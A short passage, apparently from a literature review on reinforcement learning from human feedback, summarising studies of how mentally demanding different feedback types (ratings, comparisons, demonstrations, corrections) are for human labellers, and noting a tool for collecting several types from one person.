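Unlike a program, people can also report how tiring each type of feedback is. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) asked participants whether ratings or comparisons were more mentally demanding, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured the workload of giving full demonstrations and of correcting a trained agent. Nobody appears to have repeated the six-type experiment with human labels, although *RLHF-Blender* (2023) provides an interface for collecting several types from the same person.
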